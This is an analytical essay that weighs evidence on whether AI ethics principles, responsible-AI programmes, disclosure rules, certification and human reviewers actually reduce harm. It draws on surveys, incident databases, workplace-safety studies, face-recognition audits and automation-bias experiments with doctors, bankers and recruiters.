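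The bank's AI policy might require officers to examine every refusal carefully, while branch targets leave them two minutes per case. This conflict can arise without anyone intending it when the compliance department writes the policy and the sales department sets the targets, and each can say it is doing its job.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found decoupling, a gap between stated principles and practice, at technology companies. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. The interviewees said product teams were generally friendly and rarely objected to ethics in principle, but usually put the launch first when a recommendation threatened to delay it. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive.

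Companies made this worse by judging teams on numbers such as revenue or monthly users, because ethics staff found it hard to produce a comparable number. Engineers shown tools for testing fairness asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months.

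The formal policy gave ethics staff little authority, so they had to persuade people one by one, and they took personal risks when they spoke up. One man, called Dave in the paper, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work after realising that he would have to be the whistleblower if a problem appeared around a launch, and that nothing would protect him. Ali and colleagues report that staff from marginalised groups often felt this pressure more strongly.

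These interviews show how a policy can fail, but not how often. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Those who agreed may have had unusually bad experiences, or may have held back to protect their jobs.

People outside ethics teams describe similar problems. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, mostly in technical jobs such as data analysis and IT security. Thirteen described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks, ten described departments that worked in isolation, and six saw a conflict between fairness and profit. Only three mentioned that companies were forming AI councils or steering committees.

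Ignorance of the principles doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) surveyed practitioners, most of whom rated their own understanding of ethical principles as moderate or good. Yet around 30% never worked with experts in fields such as ethics, sociology or law on their AI projects, and only about 4% always did.

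A gap between formal rules and daily work isn't always bad. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews with eight AI experts and the retrospective diaries of two engineers who had built a customer support chatbot at a software company. The chatbot first drew its answers from the company's manuals, which often differed from how support staff actually solved problems. The team rebuilt it around procedures written by people, and let support staff update its knowledge and record questions it couldn't answer. Across the diaries and interviews, authority over decisions often depended on expertise and context, not just formal roles.

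Departing from formal roles can make the system better, as when a support worker without formal authority spots a wrong answer and gets it fixed. But such a check can disappear when that person is busy or leaves. The study relies on what people reported about their own work and didn't measure whether the chatbot did less harm as a result.

### Principles as groundwork

Despite all this, principles may be worth writing. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) calls early principles and guidelines critical for developing a shared normative foundation, but says they had limited effect on software development. On this view, principles could make later changes easier by giving people a common vocabulary, a reason to object, and a starting point for rules. These benefits are plausible, but each needs its own evidence.

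A common vocabulary should help an engineer, a lawyer and a loan officer recognise the same problem, but staff may not use it. An ethics worker called Kate told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams because the words were loaded, and that she talked about making a better product instead. A company could test whether its principles help by giving staff from several departments the same cases before and after it introduces them. If the vocabulary helps, staff should agree more often afterwards about which cases are problems and why.

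Principles may also help people to object. According to earlier work cited by McNamara and colleagues, a code gives employees a reason to refuse unethical requests. A junior analyst may find it easier to point to a company rule than to tell a manager that a plan feels wrong. An experiment by DeConinck (2003), summarised by Barends and colleagues, provides some indirect support for this. Sales managers recommended harsher punishments for misconduct when the scenario included a code of ethics, so a code may affect how people judge others even if it doesn't change their own choices.

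But an objection helps only if something changes as a result. According to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers at Volkswagen objected to the cheating devices to management but did not go to the authorities. A company that claims its principles help people to object should record how often staff raise concerns, whether they cite a principle, whether the product changes, and what happens to their careers afterwards. A stronger test would be to give a company policy to one randomly chosen group of staff, ask everyone to carry out a request that violates it, and compare how many refuse in each group.

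It is easier to document that principles lead to rules. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines were voluntary and listed human agency and oversight first among seven principles. The AI Act later made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. McCormack and colleagues see the Act as turning many of the concerns behind such initiatives into enforceable law. But the EU might have adopted similar rules without the guidelines, so showing that they made a difference would require drafts or records in which legislators drew on them. Even that would not show whether such rules reduce harm.

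Principles can also turn into rules for software. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) studied 40,079 files of developers' instructions to AI coding agents, which write and change software. Of these files, 39.4% contained statements that matched one of Australia's AI ethics principles. Accountability, for example, appeared mainly as a requirement for human approval. These rules are much more concrete than a promise to be accountable, but some may be good engineering practice that developers would have followed without any principles. The rules mostly concern developers and project maintainers, and rarely mention society or the environment.

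Gao and colleagues report that nobody had tested whether the agents follow these instructions. They suggest building benchmarks to find out, and using permission settings to enforce specific limits on what an agent can do. Testing agents would be easier than testing staff, because researchers can give the same agent the same task many times, with and without the rule, and count how often it acts without approval.

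## Do companies with responsible AI programmes have fewer incidents?

A responsible AI programme adds committees, training, monitoring and audits to a company's written principles, so it could reduce harm even if the principles alone do little. The consulting firm EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that companies that have defined a clear set of responsible AI principles have experienced 30% fewer risks than companies that haven't.

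### What executives report

The figure comes from an anonymous online survey of 975 senior executives in 21 countries. According to the press release (EY, 2025), all of them had some responsibility for AI and worked for organisations with more than US$1 billion in annual revenue. The release dates the survey to July and August 2025 in one place and to August and September in another, and it gives the number of executive roles as both 10 and 11.

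Executives reported which AI risks had harmed their organisation. The most common were breaking AI regulations (57%), damage to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). "30% fewer risks" therefore seems to mean that executives at companies with principles named fewer kinds of risk, for example an average of 3.5 instead of 5. By that count, a company with one biased output would score the same as one with 10,000. EY does not report the number of companies in each group or a margin of error.

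In the same survey, 99% of executives said their organisation had lost money because of AI-related risks. That leaves only about ten of the 975 organisations without losses, so almost every company with principles must have lost money too. Companies that had lost more than US$10 million had on average 4.5 out of 10 correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 for those that had lost US$1 million or less. This comparison seems to be better evidence for controls, though it relies on executives knowing what the controls are. When EY asked them to match controls to five AI risks, only 12% got all five right, and chief risk officers did slightly worse than average.

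PwC (2025), another consulting firm, asked 310 US business leaders between 26 September and 2 October 2025 what they thought were "the biggest benefits organizations can gain" from responsible AI. PwC reports that 58% said responsible AI improves return on investment and efficiency, and that 51% mentioned better cybersecurity and data protection. However, respondents could choose these benefits without having seen them in practice.

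PwC also asked respondents how effective their own programmes were. Of those who placed their company at the "strategic" stage, 78% rated it very effective at defining and communicating its priorities, compared with 35% of those who chose the earlier "training" stage. The same people supplied both the stage and the rating, so the gap mostly shows that their answers were consistent. PwC did not report how many incidents the companies had.

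McKinsey, a third consulting firm, did ask about incidents in *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), which covers about 500 organisations surveyed in December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in it. McKinsey used their answers to score each organisation's programme on a four-level scale. The average score rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026, while the share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at about 8%.

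That is only weak evidence that better programmes don't prevent incidents. The organisations were probably using more AI than a year earlier, so the number of incidents per system may have fallen. McKinsey also added a category for controls on AI agents to its scale, so the two scores may not be fully comparable. With only about 500 organisations, the 2026 survey could easily have missed a real fall from 8% to 6%.

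The gap between EY's 99% and McKinsey's 8% is a reason to be cautious about all such figures. EY asked about financial losses from a broad range of AI-related risks and surveyed only very large companies, whereas McKinsey asked about incidents. A bank can't use either percentage to estimate how often AI systems like its own go wrong.

### How good management could explain the figures

All three firms advise companies on AI governance, so they benefit if readers conclude that governance is worthwhile. Even a survey by a neutral university could not easily show that programmes reduce risk, because well-run companies may be more likely both to adopt programmes and to avoid mistakes.

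A survey could find fewer AI risks at companies with principles even if the principles had no effect, because well-run companies may be more likely to write them. Suppose there are 100 well-run companies, with good data and experienced engineers, and 100 badly run ones. Each well-run company has experienced three kinds of AI risk, and each badly run company has experienced six. If 90 of the well-run companies and 40 of the badly run ones have principles, those 130 companies have experienced an average of 3.9 kinds of risk, 30% fewer than the average of 5.6 at the 70 companies without principles.

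A company's size and wealth can have a similar effect. McKinsey found that organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI were far more likely to report that AI had raised their profits substantially. A company that can spend that much on responsible AI probably spends far more on AI itself, which could explain the higher profits.

The way people answer can distort figures such as EY's 30% in either direction. An executive who has championed a programme may be reluctant to list failures, which would make programmes look better than they are. But a company that monitors its systems closely will know about failures that others miss, which would make its programme look worse.

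Following the same companies over time would be more informative. If a company named five kinds of risk before it adopted a programme and three afterwards, while similar companies without a programme still named five, good management in general would be a less likely explanation for the drop. EY published results from an earlier round of its survey in June 2025, but individual companies are hard to follow between rounds if they answer anonymously.

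### Monitoring and public incidents

Public records of AI failures don't depend on what executives remember or choose to admit. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, leaving out cases such as scams, misinformation and copyright disputes. They looked for signs that organisations had taken the post-deployment steps set out in the AI Act, the NIST framework and the GDPR.

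In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of post-market monitoring. This is the AI Act's requirement that the provider of a high-risk system keep collecting and analysing data on how it performs. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of the incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had brought the other 456 to light. The two groups differed enormously in how often they seemed to comply with the monitoring requirement (the numbers of compliant incidents follow from the paper's percentages):

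| Who detected the incident | Incidents | At least partly compliant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own monitoring | 24 | 21 | 87.5% |
| Outsiders | 456 | 24 | 5.3% |

Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may be the most effective step organisations can take. Their comparison can't show whether this is true, because they used the way an incident was detected to decide whether the organisation had complied. Their coding scheme lists the detection method and keywords about monitoring as the two kinds of evidence for post-market monitoring.

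Mumtaz and colleagues report a difference that would be extremely unlikely if detection and compliance were independent, but their scheme had already connected the two, so the result is almost no evidence that compliance prevents harm. A study of house fires would have the same problem if it decided whether a house had a smoke alarm partly by checking whether an alarm woke the residents. Nearly all the fires discovered by an alarm would be in houses recorded as having one. The study could then report a huge difference in recorded alarm ownership between fires discovered by alarms and fires discovered by neighbours, while showing almost nothing about whether alarms prevent damage.

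The paper acknowledges that 24 incidents is a small sample, that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in general, and that the database probably omits many incidents that organisations find and fix themselves. It doesn't list the overlap in the coding as a limitation.

The 77.1% figure also needs care because it comes from an automated keyword search of incident reports, most of which describe what went wrong. A news story about a chatbot that gave someone dangerous advice may not mention the company's monitoring plan, even if it has one. Mumtaz and colleagues have a separate category for insufficient evidence, but they still describe the 77.1% as non-compliance. The same problem affects their finding that 99.6% of incidents lacked evidence of a data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation examines the risks of using personal data. The GDPR doesn't require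 organisations to publish these assessments. Mumtaz and colleagues recommend that future work compare their automated coding with expert judgment.

Most of the organisations could not have broken the monitoring rule either. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, four years after the earliest incidents in the sample, and its duties for high-risk systems had not started to apply when the incidents happened. Many of the incidents also took place outside the EU. The figure describes how often public reports mention something that the Act will require of some providers.

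Even if every incident were coded correctly, the database couldn't show whether monitoring prevents incidents, because it leaves out systems that had none. If monitoring works well, companies will fix many problems before anyone outside notices, and the database will never include them. The study does suggest that companies rarely discover the failures that become public.

### What companies tell investors

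Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, must disclose AI risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, whether or not they have a responsible AI programme. They can be liable if they mislead investors, so these disclosures are more credible than a page of principles on a website.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether such filings had covered the kinds of harm that companies' AI systems later caused. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk. The models' labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after.

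In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next regular filing. For example, in November 2024 changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose that type of risk. Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk involved in another incident that month, when Google's chatbot told a student to die.

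The gap depends heavily on who is harmed. Companies disclosed the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as false information and security weaknesses, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose the risks that could cost them money. People who suffer discrimination can sue or complain, but damage to public debate has no particular victim who could sue.

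This explanation seems plausible, but the researchers could see only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. They also tested a simpler explanation, that companies disclose some risks more often just because they disclose more overall. They shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year and counted how many matched an earlier disclosure. By chance, 29% of the harms to society would have matched, but only 1% did.

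The result also depends on how strictly the researchers match incidents to disclosures. If they use seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the undisclosed share falls from 50% to 42%. If a disclosure of any AI harm counts as a match, the share falls to 26%. Even matching by the 24 types is lenient, because a general warning that AI may produce inaccurate results can match an incident without describing anything like it.

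Disclosure has improved, with the undisclosed share of incidents falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The share fell because incidents of a disclosed type rose from roughly 20 a quarter in 2021 to roughly 70 a quarter by early 2026, while the number of undisclosed ones hardly changed. Better disclosure can therefore coincide with more recorded incidents. These figures don't show that AI became more dangerous, because more AI systems were in use and reporters were paying more attention.

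Tesla shows even more clearly why disclosure is different from safety. It had already disclosed the relevant type of risk for 93% of its incidents, the highest share among the eight companies with the most disclosed incidents. It had warned investors about accidents involving its driver-assistance features, and accidents happened anyway. Perhaps there would have been more without the attention that such a warning brings inside a company, but the study can't show whether this is true, because it also starts from incidents.

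Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise an existing risk disclosure to name the technology, product or harm involved. Companies themselves reported just 33 of the incidents (1.7%), so a count of a company's AI failures based on its own statements will miss almost all of them.

Companies had previously disclosed the type of risk for 58% of incidents when they had provided the AI system, but for only 24% when they had just used it, as a bank does when it buys its scoring system from someone else. Companies that use another firm's AI may rely on general warnings about their own products, which can miss risks specific to AI, such as the provider changing the model without telling its customers.

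### Safety certificates and injuries

Researchers in other fields have measured whether governance reduces harm. The closest parallel to a responsible AI programme is probably OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it sets requirements for procedures rather than results, and outside bodies can certify organisations that meet them.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined data from certification bodies for 1995 to 2016 with official injury records for individual US workplaces. The study compared certified workplaces, roughly 300 according to BSI, which published the standard, with similar uncertified ones.

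They found that certified workplaces had fewer injuries to begin with, which is the same problem as in EY's survey. They dealt with it by using difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes instead of levels. For example, suppose certified workplaces go from 5 injuries per 100 workers to 3.6, while similar workplaces without a certificate go from 6 to 5.4. The uncertified workplaces improved by 10%, so the certified ones would probably have fallen from 5 to 4.5 anyway. Their actual rate of 3.6 is 20% lower than 4.5, and the researchers would attribute that difference to the certificate.

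For the real workplaces, Viswanathan and colleagues also estimated that certification reduced the total number of injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a change of job or restricted duties by 24%. This is a large effect for a standard that only prescribes procedures. BSI overstates the evidence when it says the research "conclusively" proves the benefit, because the method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without certification. That assumption could fail if, for example, a new manager who cares about safety both sought a certificate and fixed dangerous machines.

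A Danish study of workplace safety certification raises this doubt. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 Danish workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 similar ones that didn't. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The study also found no reduction in reportable accidents overall.

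This could mean that safer workplaces choose to be certified and the certificate adds nothing. It could also mean that workplaces improve while they prepare for the audit, so a comparison that starts two years earlier may already include part of the benefit. Dyreborg and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their data can't distinguish between them. A bank would face the same question if its error rate fell in the year before it received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

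Certified companies can also be more dangerous than others. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a Spanish survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 were certified. Certified firms had fewer minor and serious accidents per employee, but these differences weren't statistically significant. They had 0.59 fatal accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.05 at the other firms, and this difference was significant.

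The study compared firms at a single point in time, and certification was more common in industries with more accidents, so the results don't show that certification makes work more dangerous. Similarly, if banks and hospitals certify their AI programmes while companies that only use AI to sort photographs don't, certified companies could have more serious incidents even if certification makes each of them safer. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also warn that firms may adopt a standard mainly for their image, a form of decoupling.

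These studies make it plausible that a certified programme can reduce harm, but they don't settle how often it does. Reducing harm may be harder for a responsible AI programme than for a workplace safety programme, because a responsible AI committee has to find errors before it can learn from them. An applicant who is wrongly refused a loan may never find out, whereas a worker who loses a finger knows at once, and so does the employer.

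### Publishing records of mine safety

After an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, the US Congress required mine owners registered with the SEC to list serious violations, proposed penalties and deaths in their regular financial reports. They also had to report within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger.

The mine safety regulator had published inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, but few people visited the site, and combining the records of all of a company's mines took some work. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, could therefore test what happens when companies have to report already public information to their investors.

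The rule covered 151 companies. The researchers compared their mines with mines whose owners weren't registered with the SEC, before and after the rule, again using difference-in-differences. Relative to the other mines, violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. But labour productivity in coal mines also fell, which added labour costs of about 0.9% of revenue.

Christensen and colleagues checked the result in several ways. From 2000 until the rule began, changes in these outcomes didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Both groups also reacted in the same way to a 2006 law that applied to all mines and that Congress had also passed after fatal accidents, which suggests that public anger about a disaster didn't affect SEC-registered companies more. Inspectors might have started recording serious violations as minor ones, which companies didn't have to disclose,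 but the number of minor violations didn't rise. A fall in injuries is also harder to explain by gentler inspections than a fall in violations.

It is less clear why the rule worked. The researchers point to investors: after a company reported an imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise to invest responsibly. However, *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, a study of coal companies, found that the market didn't react to the safety incidents in their regular reports. Investors may notice an urgent report of a single danger but ignore a long table in an annual report. Managers may also have acted because they disliked seeing the record under their company's name.

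The rule differs from a statement of principles in ways that a responsible AI programme could copy. An outside inspector had found each violation. The company had to publish specific facts, including embarrassing ones, in a fixed form and where people with power over it would read them. By contrast, companies judged for themselves which AI risks were important in the SEC filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, and most of those filings contain little about actual failures.

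A similar rule for AI would require a company to report, for instance, how many wrong decisions an outside inspector found in a sample of 1,000. The mining result gives some reason to expect an effect, but mines had already been inspected for decades, and there is no record to publish if nobody inspects the AI system.

### Naming companies in a public audit

The most direct evidence about AI comes from an audit of commercial products. Gender Shades tested face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii, which sells Face++, and found that it made far more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. The published results named each company.

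In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates had fallen most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates had also fallen, so the companies hadn't simply shifted errors from one group to another.

The researchers also tested products from two companies that the original audit had not named. Amazon's product was wrong for 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the one from Kairos, a smaller firm, was wrong for 22.5%. This suggests that public attention had pushed the three named companies to fix a problem that others had not fixed.

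This comparison is weaker than the one for mines. There were only five companies, and Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so they couldn't compare those companies' changes with the changes at the three named companies. Amazon and Kairos may have been worse from the start or improving just as fast. The named companies might have released better versions anyway, since face analysis was advancing quickly. But three large improvements in seven months, greatest for the group on which the audit had found the worst problem, are unlikely to be a coincidence.

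The test also differs from real use. The researchers used the same photographs of politicians in both audits, so a company could in principle have improved its results more on similar pictures than on others. Fewer errors also don't necessarily mean less harm, because more accurate face analysis can make surveillance more effective. *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2023) says that researchers still struggled to understand the real-world impact of such audits.

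This audit differs from a company's promise to be fair because outsiders chose the test, published the score next to the company's name, and could repeat the measurement. The audit didn't set a pass mark, but it gave engineers a specific number to improve and managers a public reason to let them. New York City has since made bias audits compulsory for some hiring software, a test of whether such audits also work when the law requires them.

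### The missing outcome data

The studies of workplaces and mines depended on years of injury records from organisations with and without the measure in question. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues find no standard requirements for monitoring and reporting incidents. They also note that no widely used system records near misses, such as a wrong dose that a nurse notices in time, although other high-risk industries routinely record them.

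Without such records, researchers can't repeat the OHSAS 18001 study for ISO/IEC 42001. Besides lists of certified companies, they would need comparable error counts from companies with and without a certificate. They could get these, for example, by rechecking a random sample of loan decisions every year at banks in both groups, starting well before the certified banks begin preparing for certification.

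A large company could run a better test by itself. Suppose a bank has 60 AI systems and its new committee can review only 30 of them this year. It could draw lots to decide which 30 go first and compare errors in the two halves after a year. Good management couldn't explain a difference, since the same managers run both halves. With 60 systems, the bank would detect only a large effect, and it would have to leave out of the draw any systems that the law requires it to review at once. But it would learn more about its own programme than from another survey of executives.

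## Do reviewers catch AI errors in experiments?

In experiments with doctors, bankers and recruiters, reviewers caught some AI errors but missed many, even when the AI system performed very badly. Individual reviewers are easier to study than whole companies because researchers can decide in advance which AI outputs are wrong and count how many the reviewers correct.

### Doctors and a failing AI system

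The experiment by Schlicker and colleagues is the clearest test of whether people notice that a system has stopped working. The paper describes all 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Of the other 30, 19 were doctors in their first years of practice and 11 were experienced doctors.

Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. They could replay a recording as often as they liked, and they also saw two pictures of the sound. The researchers told them that the AI system had been 96% accurate in tests, but had actually written its recommendations themselves. Nine of the ten recommendations were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the researchers also paired each recording with pictures of a different one, as an extra clue that something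 had gone wrong.

In the first block, participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly, while the AI alone would have classified 90% correctly. Even if they all missed the AI's only mistake, they must have overridden about 10% of its correct recommendations. This false override rate was higher if some of them caught the mistake.

The results for human review were better in the middle blocks, when the AI was right only 60% and then 50% of the time. Participants using the AI did better than the AI alone, so they corrected more errors than they added. But they did worse than they did unaided. A hospital relying on the failing system would have been better off adding these reviewers, and better off still having them work without it.

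In the last block, where every AI recommendation was wrong, accuracy fell to 58%, meaning participants caught 58% of the errors. Random guessing would have caught about 50%.

Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's, a form of cognitive forcing. The researchers expected this to help, but in the last block these participants got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided answers in that block were as accurate as in earlier blocks, but the AI's recommendations were always wrong, and some participants changed a correct answer to follow the AI.

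The evidence that judging first did any harm is weaker. The paper reports a statistically significant difference in how the two groups' results changed over the four blocks. However, a simple comparison of 52% and 65%, using the paper's standard deviations, gives a p-value of about 0.09, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Averaged over all four blocks, the two groups hardly differed.

When the researchers asked participants about the experience at the end, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. Asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although the system had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

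People can therefore correct individual mistakes without realising that the system itself has failed. A loan officer who overrides four strange scores in a morning, for example, may assume the applicants are unusual and never report a fault. This matters because the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stop it.

Schlicker and colleagues warn that real malfunctions may be subtler than this one, or may come and go. They also can't tell whether the wrong recommendations or the mismatched pictures affected the results in the last block more. Few of the participants were heart specialists, and on average the group rated their skill at listening to hearts as middling, but the results stayed the same when the researchers took experience into account.

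### Wrong suggestions in medical images

Experience did seem to matter in an earlier study of breast X-rays. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated images alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

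The most experienced group was more than twice as likely to be right as the least experienced, but it was still wrong on more than half of these images. A hospital or bank that has senior staff review AI outputs may catch more errors at a higher cost per case, but it should still expect to miss many.

These percentages don't show how many cancers the radiologists would have missed, because some wrong ratings matter more than others. The radiologists rated images on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which a higher category means that an image looks more suspicious. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, accounts for the seriousness of errors by grouping the categories into benign, uncertain and malignant. A trainee who chooses category 5 when the correct category is 4 still counts as right because both are in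 the malignant group, whereas one who chooses category 2 has made a serious mistake.

A later study in the journal *Radiology* did measure missed cancers. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press report, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images less thoroughly. This adds to the ratings by suggesting that some readers missed cancers because they searched less, rather than because they searched properly and then discounted what they saw.

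An AI system can also raise a false alarm, and people may go along with that too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with and once without AI. The AI sometimes marked a harmless blood vessel as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. The table shows how often readers nevertheless rated those scans as unremarkable:

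| Readers | Without AI | With a false alarm from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The very experienced readers weren't swayed at all, unlike the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study. There were only nine readers, so the difference between the two studies may be due to who took part. It may also be easier for experts to dismiss a mark than to find an unmarked cancer.

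The inexperienced readers were suspicious of 23 of the 30 scans when the AI gave a false alarm and 11 when they had no AI, so the false alarm accounts for roughly 12 of the 23. Counting all 23 as automation bias would overstate the AI's effect. A company that only counts how often staff agree with a wrong output will blame the AI for mistakes they would have made anyway.

### Biased advice in lending and hiring

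The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment, on work closer to that of a bank's loan officers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources, to test whether they would resist an AI system that discriminated (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

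The researchers needed applicants whose real performance they knew, so they asked 528 members of the public to solve as many sums as they could in five minutes, and to play a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. They then trained AI models on the results. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, while the "generic" ones also used gender and nationality. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

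Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. One group decided alone, one with advice from the fair AI and one with advice from the generic AI. To give them a reason to choose carefully, the researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers also told the people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, a plain warning that a loan officer at a real bank would rarely get.

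Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, so their review did not filter out discrimination. In a questionnaire afterwards, they also rated the two systems as equally fair.

Neither system had much influence, however. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had picked at random. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an AI's advice, rather than automation bias. But they were no better at rejecting bad advice than good advice, and whether the AI was fair made little difference to their choices.

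The advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals chose women somewhat more often than comparable men, although 51% of them had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. This advantage disappeared with the fair AI. According to the conference paper, professionals who used the generic AI discriminated against women.

The last result is less certain than it sounds. The team's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), mentions a bias against women in its summary, but in its detailed results both systems reduced discrimination against men. It is safe to say that the generic AI moved choices towards men, but less clear whether it moved them past equal treatment. The generic AI also made people less likely to choose Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

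The more strongly people had said they preferred women or Italians, the more often they chose them. This link was about equally strong with either AI and with none, so the fair AI didn't stop people from acting on their own preferences. A bank that removes gender from its scoring system but lets officers freely override the scores could bring back part of the bias.

The researchers could not have identified the careful reviewers by asking people either, because professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. A company that surveys its staff about how critically they use a system will learn what they believe about themselves, which may have little to do with what they decide.

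#### What the company wants

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals about their reasons. Most saw their job as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. One finance worker, asked about a recommendation that took nationality into account, replied, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

The interviewees also said they lacked guidance on when to override an AI system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the research centre's own summary, lists clear guidelines among its main recommendations. Most interviewees didn't know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, particularly by AI. Yet 71% of the professionals in the experiment said their company had a diversity policy, and of those, 77% thought it was well or very well implemented.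 A company can evidently have a diversity policy that its staff rate highly without giving loan officers guidance on what to do about a biased score.

Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are. The experiment also can't show that loyalty to an employer caused anyone to accept discriminatory advice, because it didn't vary company policy. A follow-up could test this by telling half the participants that their company will judge them on fairness and the other half that it will judge them on profit.

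#### Racial bias in choosing candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington experiment, studied how people made hiring decisions with advice from an AI system that favoured candidates of one race. According to *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates without AI advice. With advice from the biased system, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

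"Up to" means this is the highest figure, not the average, but it is still far above the 55% in the European experiment. The two figures measure slightly different things: one is how often people chose the applicant with the better grade, and the other is how often they chose someone from the favoured group. The European professionals had also received an explicit warning and seen a list of the AI's preferences, which may have made them more sceptical.

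A bank can't assume that either rate applies to its own officers. But both experiments show that people who treat groups equally when they decide alone may stop doing so once an AI system advises them. A bank would miss this if it checked only its officers' unaided decisions or only the AI for bias.

### Checking language models

A credit score is a single number, but a language model can write a diagnosis, a legal memo or a summary of a customer's file and give reasons for what it wrote. Those reasons could help a reviewer find a mistake, or they could make a wrong answer more convincing. There is still little evidence on this from professionals.

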